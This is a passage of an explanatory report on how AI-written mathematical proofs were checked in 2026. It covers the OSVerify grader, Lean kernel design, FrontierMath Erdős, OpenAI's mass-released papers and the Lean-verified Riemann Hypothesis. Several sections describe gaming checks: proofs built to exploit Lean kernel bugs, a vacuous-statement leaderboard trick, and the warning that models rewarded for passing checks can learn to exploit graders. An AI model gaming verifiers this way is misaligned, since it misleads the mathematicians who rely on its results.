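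The Putnam100 results probably overstate how well the method works. The correct solutions are official ones and models wrote all the wrong ones, so a grader could do well partly by recognizing polished writing. Much of the validator's training data also came from other Putnam problems. On FirstProof-Eval, which is a better guide to research mathematics, OSVerify still accepted about 40% of the wrong solutions.

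OSVerify makes many more calls to the model than a single reading, but the extra computing doesn't explain its advantage. When both used about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting rejected 41% of the wrong solutions and OSVerify rejected 86%. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the best settings for each budget.

The validator can also improve other graders. When Nie and colleagues used it to check the objections from Barkallah's block method on Hard2Verify, the share of wrong solutions rejected within the 5% limit rose from 90% to 94%.

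### Why more votes stop helping

Repeated voting estimates how likely a model is to reject a particular solution. More votes make the estimate more precise, but they don't change that probability.

Suppose the model rejects a correct solution in 30% of readings because its notation is unusual, and rejects a wrong solution in only 10% because its error is subtle. After a few votes on each, either solution might have more rejections. After 1,000 votes on each, the correct solution will almost certainly have more. Any threshold low enough to reject the wrong solution will then also reject the correct one.

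The measurements fit this explanation. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of readings by gpt-oss-120b from 16 to 64, the share of wrong solutions it rejected within the 5% limit fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval.

OSVerify does better because it prompts the model with different questions, first about particular parts of the solution and then about particular objections. This can raise the chance of noticing an error that an ordinary reading usually misses. But its gains also level off. Most of the benefit from splitting solutions came from the first two rounds. Extra validator votes helped mainly when the limit on false rejections was very strict, because a small error in the vote count could then push a correct solution over the threshold for rejection.

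If the proposer never raises the real error, the validator cannot catch it, however many votes are taken. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already did nearly as well as it could with the errors the proposer raised, so training it brought no improvement.

### How many solutions an expert has to read

Nie and colleagues' formula for the experts' workload uses the share of right solutions *p*, the false acceptance rate *a* and the false rejection rate *r*:

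reviews per right solution kept = 1 + (1 − *p*)*a* / [*p*(1 − *r*)].

The 1 is the right solution, and the rest is the number of wrong solutions that pass for each right one that passes. The result equals 1 divided by the grader's precision.

Suppose that 5% of the candidates are correct and the grader rejects 5% of the correct ones. Then 1 − *p* and 1 − *r* are both 0.95 and cancel, leaving 1 + *a*/0.05. For gpt-oss-120b on FirstProof-Eval, this gives the following results.

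| Method | False acceptance rate | Reviews per right solution kept |
|---|---|---|
| No grader | 100% | 20 |
| Voting | 64.1% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 42.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 37.7% | 8.5 |

Experts would need to do about a third fewer reviews with OSVerify than with voting. But roughly eight of every nine solutions it passed would still be wrong, so its approval would only mean that a solution is worth checking.

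Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weak graders, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the grader to solve. Stronger models would probably accept fewer wrong solutions, but the advantage over voting could be larger or smaller.

The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same solutions they tested the graders on. On FirstProof-Eval, a 5% limit allows only one false rejection among the 35 correct solutions. That result is consistent with an underlying false rejection rate of up to about 15%, so a user who applied the same threshold to new research proofs might reject more correct solutions than expected.

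In a fairer test on Putnam100, the thresholds were set using 100 other right solutions. With a 5% limit on rejecting right solutions, voting could not reject anything, because even a unanimous 16 votes to reject were not enough evidence to stay within the limit. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 right ones. Its advantage over voting therefore doesn't depend on choosing the threshold from the test data, at least on contest problems. The test was not repeated on research problems, where a user would have trouble finding 100 right solutions to set a threshold.

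All these error rates could also change if a developer used the grader to train a solver. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) concludes from a survey of 58 studies that models can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

### Mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints

To check real research papers, Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on stronger models. They reviewed 11 of OpenAI's preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. In all 11, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision.

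*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists GPT-6 Astra as the model behind these reviews, so the reviewer and the solver came from the same model family. A related model can therefore find errors that the solver's own checks missed, particularly if it has to name them and someone else can confirm them.

The reviews don't give an error rate for OSVerify, because Nie and colleagues don't report how many of its other objections the experts dismissed or how many mistakes it missed. It is also unclear how a grader that returns only PASS or REJECT should treat these preprints. Rejecting all 11 is right for a user who wants every step to be correct, but it would discard good results for someone who wants to know whether the main theorem holds.

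OSVerify also graded the work of an AI system trying to prove three open statements in the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory and geometry. It approved the system's final proofs, and experts later confirmed all three. This is encouraging, but three cases are too few to show how reliable its approvals are.

### An error that 12 rounds of review missed

The Manin constant is a number attached to an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic curve important in number theory. It compares two natural ways of measuring along the curve, one from the curve's own equation and the other from a map onto it from another well-studied curve. Manin conjectured in 1971 that the constant is always 1 or −1 for a certain standard choice of curve. *On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) presents a proof.

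An earlier version of the manuscript contained an error that was missed by human readers and by twelve rounds of AI review with Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify then found the error and suggested a fix.

The reviewers came from two model families, but their approvals were not 12 independent pieces of evidence. If each round had had an independent 50% chance of noticing the error, all 12 would have missed it only about once in 4,000 times. Even with a 20% chance per round, all 12 would have missed it only about 7% of the time. More likely, the error was hard for models from both families to see in an ordinary review.

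Kim's and Goel's studies had already found that models from different developers share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement that supports this, in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

OSVerify found the error using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra, so a newer model or a new model family can't explain the result. The procedure probably does, since it had the model examine parts of the argument separately and checked each suspicion. But neither account of the case describes an ordinary review of the same manuscript by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may have noticed the error by luck or for some other reason.

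This is also a single case, reported by people with a stake in it. Shurui Liu is an author of the manuscript, the OSVerify paper and the *Notes*. The case shows that reviewers from different families can all miss the same error, but not how often this happens.

The published proof includes a different kind of check on one of its steps. Chi and colleagues first show that the constant must be ±1 or ±2, then rule out ±2 with two arguments that use different mathematics. That step fails only if both arguments are wrong. A second proof like this can be a more independent check than rereading the first, even if the same people or models wrote both.

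## From July to November 2026, mass-produced proofs and checking in Lean

By autumn 2026, AI systems were producing proofs faster than referees could read them, even when the referees used AI. OpenAI released more than 700 papers in one evening in October, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of about 17 million lines. Much of the confidence in these results came from Lean, which checks every step without relying on a language model's judgment.

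### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. For example, one proof of "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true" is a small function that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the pair in reverse order. A function that returned the pair unchanged would have the wrong type, and Lean would reject it. The proof term for a hard theorem works the same way but has a vast number of parts.

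People and models rarely write proof terms directly. They write shorter commands, which a large program called the elaborator turns into a term. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the term step by step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing its business. *Lean*, MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. A mistake by the model or a bug in the elaborator can produce a bad term, but the kernel should reject it.

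The kernel can have bugs too, so programmers have written others from scratch. Slides from Lean (2026) list the reference kernel in C++, nanoda in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself, among others. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one has a bug.

Checking a proof in Lean differs from having a second language model grade it. In First Proof's second round, ChatGPT cited a theorem that didn't exist, and a model grading the proof might have accepted it because it sounded plausible. In Lean, the solver would have had to find the theorem in a library, prove it, or leave a visible gap. Lean's kernel is no more likely to miss an error because the solver missed it, so in this sense the check is independent of the solver.

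It also remains useful when right solutions are rare. In the earlier example with 10 right solutions among 1,000, the grader's precision was only 4%. A checker that passed one in 10,000 wrong proofs would have a precision of about 99%.

Failure to get a proof through Lean is much weaker evidence, because the argument may be correct even if the author couldn't supply every detail.

### Bugs in the checkers

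The figure of one in 10,000 accounts only for accidents. But someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for a bug, and AI makes that search easier.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.) The file had no marked gaps, and Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain complicated definitions. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick on 28 July to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

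Separately written kernels were only a partial defence. According to the release note from Lean (2026), nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs, so the two kernels are close to independent for ordinary errors, but not for a proof designed to exploit bugs in both. This matters for AI solvers because a developer who rewards a model for passing the check may also reward it for finding such bugs.

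A bug outside the kernel can also mislead a user. The security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to test a code-review tool and found a fault in how Lean cuts up text. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the result, a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue tick marks beside it.

These cases are a good reason to run several up-to-date checkers on an important proof. They are weaker evidence against ordinary Lean proofs, since they depended on someone exploiting a specific fault.

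### What a Lean check leaves open

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a proof proves the statement in the file. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". According to Xataka, the questions are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

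Some hidden assumptions are easy to find. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, rests on three standard axioms, and a command prints every axiom a theorem uses. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a proof, and everything that depends on the missing proof can still compile. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also mentions native_decide, a shortcut that hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so users have to trust more code.

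An assumption inside the theorem's statement is harder to catch. If a researcher proves "if this estimate holds, then the conjecture holds", Lean will accept the proof and the list of axioms will look normal. A reader who doesn't notice the "if" will think the researcher has proved the conjecture.

The statement can also mean something different from what its author intended. In Lean, 1/2 equals 0 if both numbers are natural numbers, because natural-number division drops the remainder. Suppose a conjecture is that at least (1/2)*n* of *n* points have some property. If the author accidentally writes the fraction with natural numbers, the formal version requires only that at least 0 points have the property. This is true for every set of points, and a model could prove it in one line.

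Something similar reportedly happened in a contest to verify zk circuits, which let someone prove that a computation is correct without revealing its data. *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits* describes statements of the form "if *p*, then *q*", which are true whenever *p* is false, so a proof of one can be valid but worthless. A contestant apparently made *p* false throughout and took over the leaderboard. The post's author was unsure that the trick worked exactly this way, so the post is only weak evidence, but the logic is sound.

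Lean also can't determine whether a result is new, as the Erdős problem from an old Chinese selection test showed.

### FrontierMath Erdős

On 1 September 2026, Epoch announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that requires a complete formal proof or disproof of an open problem in Lean. The original FrontierMath compares final answers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult, about a tenth of those still unsolved. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality by August.

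Fifty of the formal statements came from Google's Formal Conjectures project, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Burnham reports that these 18 are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but that Epoch's staff are not Lean experts and were looking for more reviewers. Checking would be worthwhile even if the error rate were low. If each of the 18 had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there would be a 60% chance that at least one was wrong. At 1% each, the chance would still be 17%.

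Only the statements that a model proves or disproves need a close reading at first. An expert can compare a few lines of Lean with Erdős's wording much faster than anyone could referee the proof. Disproofs need extra care, because a missing condition in the formal statement can create a counterexample that doesn't apply to the original problem.

The checking program is Comparator, from the non-profit organization that develops Lean. It compares the theorem in a submission with a trusted copy of the statement, checks which axioms the proof uses, and runs the proof through the kernel. Its developers designed it to withstand attempts to cheat, although a submission that exploited the bug from July could get past it.

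Five models each tried every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. They had a collection of mathematics papers and a computer algebra system, but no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%). It spent $218 disproving problem 74 with a counterexample and $247 proving problem 126. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups. These attempts don't count towards the score. Astra solved five problems at least once.

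| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three solved problems cost more, so the official score depends heavily on the budget. Spending more did not guarantee success, however, and 172 attempts at other problems failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

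A model with a low score could also have done some good mathematics. It has to find a proof and then formalize it, so a model that found a correct argument in prose but ran out of money while translating it into Lean would score zero. As a measure of mathematical discovery, the benchmark probably has a high false rejection rate, in exchange for very few false acceptances.

### Eighteen pages, 1.2 million lines

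Formalizing a proof can be much more work than writing it. The Erdős unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved Erdős's conjecture about the answer. The written proof took 18 pages, and a later project to formalize it in Lean produced 1.2 million lines of code.

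Burnham explains that most of this code was needed to prove a single deep result. The paper could cite that result, but it was not yet in Lean's standard library, so the Lean version had to derive it from first principles.

Fermat's Last Theorem required even more code. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. Anthropic used Claude to formalize it, and TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that the result is 13 million lines long, over five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic says it expected the job to take years, but its model finished in 11 days with little supervision. The model's agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

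Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, uses the term "de Bruijn factor" for the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. If a printed page holds about 50 lines, the factor is roughly 1,300 for the unit distance proof and 2,000 for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Both figures exaggerate how much detail the argument itself needs, because the formal proof includes background that the human proof only cites.

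Later projects may be able to reuse that background. Buzzard said that AI-written code like that in the Fermat formalization was now robust enough for others to build on. If so, the second formal proof in a field should take much less work than the first, though a problem that draws on a field not yet formalized will still take a lot. For now, a Lean certificate is easiest to get where mathematicians have already formalized the theory.

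### The Navier–Stokes certificate and its paper

OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in the summer of 2026. noze reports that the main files contained no "sorry", no added axioms and no native_decide, so they pass the mechanical tests for hidden assumptions. A human reader still has to compare each formal statement with the conjecture it is supposed to express.

A different mismatch appeared after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI released a paper along with a Lean proof, and readers naturally took the Lean proof as a check on the paper.

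But a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

This case shows that a certificate covers only the formal proof, not that Lean accepted an easier problem. The theorem may be right even if the paper has a serious error, and checking in Lean would not reveal that error. Mathematicians who want to learn from the result will rely on the paper, which Lean has not checked.

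### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the papers contain claimed solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems, out of 4,000 that OpenAI had given its agents. Solutions to 127 of these problems came with Lean code, and OpenAI published the agents' internal reasoning for ten. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long.

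Other counts differ. allAfrica's *Ai Smashes the Foundations of the Global Kingdom of Mathematics* reports about 300 formally verified results, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in all. Some of these figures may refer to papers or partial results, while others refer to whole problems. The lower Lean figure is safer to use because it comes from a report that compares it directly with the number of problems solved.

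By that count, 245 problems had no Lean proof. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each one, the work would take 4,900 hours, and only a few people would be qualified to check some of the problems.

The number of problems attempted also affects how much we can trust an unchecked solution. Suppose a model writes correct proofs for 300 of 4,000 problems and wrong ones for the other 3,700. A grader that passes only 2% of the wrong proofs and rejects 10% of the correct ones would accept 270 correct proofs and 74 wrong ones. About one in five accepted proofs would be wrong, even though 2% is far below the false acceptance rates of most graders on university-level proofs. OpenAI has not released data on which problems its agents failed to solve, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

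Early on, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, wrote in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians on the social network X had found some proofs to be simply wrong. He also asked whether readers could trust the Lean-checked papers after the problem with Navier–Stokes. These quick impressions, based partly on social media posts, are little help in estimating how many papers are wrong. Nie and colleagues reported confirmed mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they reviewed. This is firmer evidence that OpenAI's papers can contain errors, though the main conclusions of those preprints survived.

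Many mathematicians objected to how the labs worked, even when the theorems were true. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields Medalists published an open letter, which more than 8,000 colleagues later signed. They argued that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. On this view, a verified proof that nobody understands may do harm, because it removes the incentive to work on the problem and discover useful ideas along the way.

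OpenAI replied that it had consulted an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians about how to release the October results. It also shared some of the models' reasoning and promised to pay for conferences where mathematicians could study the work. But Woit pointed out that the group had asked the labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and he thought OpenAI had ignored the group's recommendations.

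On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, but it withheld the entire 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Withholding it avoids giving mathematicians another unchecked paper to deal with, but also prevents outsiders from finding errors.

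### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. These points control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no full proof in prose.

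thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as writing that he and Claude had "formalized the arguments without assumptions". Since nobody could read the whole library, confidence in this claim had to come from machines and from a close reading of the statement.

The statement was the easier part, because neither Alpöge nor Claude had written it. It was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before. In ordinary notation, it is:

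for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. A formal statement that did not exclude them would be false. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there and the condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes that point. The real part is a real number, so 1/2 here means one half, not zero.

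An extra restriction in the statement could have made the problem easy. For example, a statement covering only zeros with real part greater than 1 would have been true because there are no such zeros. The actual statement is one line long and has no such restriction, and specialists in number theory and Lean reviewed it before anyone had a proof to defend.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began publishing a log of checks within hours. The table shows the main results he had recorded by late evening on 20 November (UTC) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

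| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | only the three standard ones |
| Recheck every file with Lean's kernel | all accepted |
| nanoda on the complete exported proof | accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche on the complete exported proof | accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean on every file | all accepted, five after raising a limit on computing steps |
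| Compare the five theorems with trusted statements | all match |
| Lean's kernel on the complete exported proof | still running |

For the comparison, the checkers used a file that imports only Mathlib and contains the five statements with "sorry" in place of each proof. The program con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly those statements. The statements include the Riemann Hypothesis and the same claim for a wider class of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. This wider claim is often called the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The statements don't cover even broader versions of the hypothesis.

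The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct. It answers each of Buzzard's four questions and reports that dozens of people had compiled the library and produced the same export file. The organization that develops Lean endorsed the statement.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's log showed this check still running on 22 November. Someone else may have finished it first. The kernel had already accepted all 175,187 files individually, and other checkers had accepted the whole export, so the unfinished run gives little reason to doubt the proof.

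Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is based on the same model family as the solver. Claude only helped run other programs and was not asked whether the proof was right, so this was not a same-family check. Anyone can download the files, confirm that they match his, and run the same programs without Claude. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

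Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, given that the statement is correct. Kumar's trick in July showed that a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers, so agreement between ordinary checkers can't rule out a deceptive proof. But a fake would also have to get past con-leche and another checker, con-ron, which both come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. The version of Lean that compiled the library had the text-handling bug that Trail of Bits found, but the outside checkers examined the exported proof and didn't rely on Lean's tick marks.

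Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all of its arguments. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a project to map the library, divides the argument into 14 components. The main difficulty is one estimate about sums over prime numbers, and the hypothesis follows from that estimate in two further stages.

The project also checked those later stages separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption. Lean accepts them in that form, and a careless reader could miss that the result is conditional. The complete library also proves the estimate, so it establishes the hypothesis without that assumption.

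The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider awarding its prize until at least two years after the proof appears in an eligible publication, and only if mathematicians generally accept the result. Meanwhile, mathematicians are studying a draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked on the hypothesis without AI. He says it is far from ready and has problems. If he can repair it, mathematicians will have a proof that a person wrote and other people can read.
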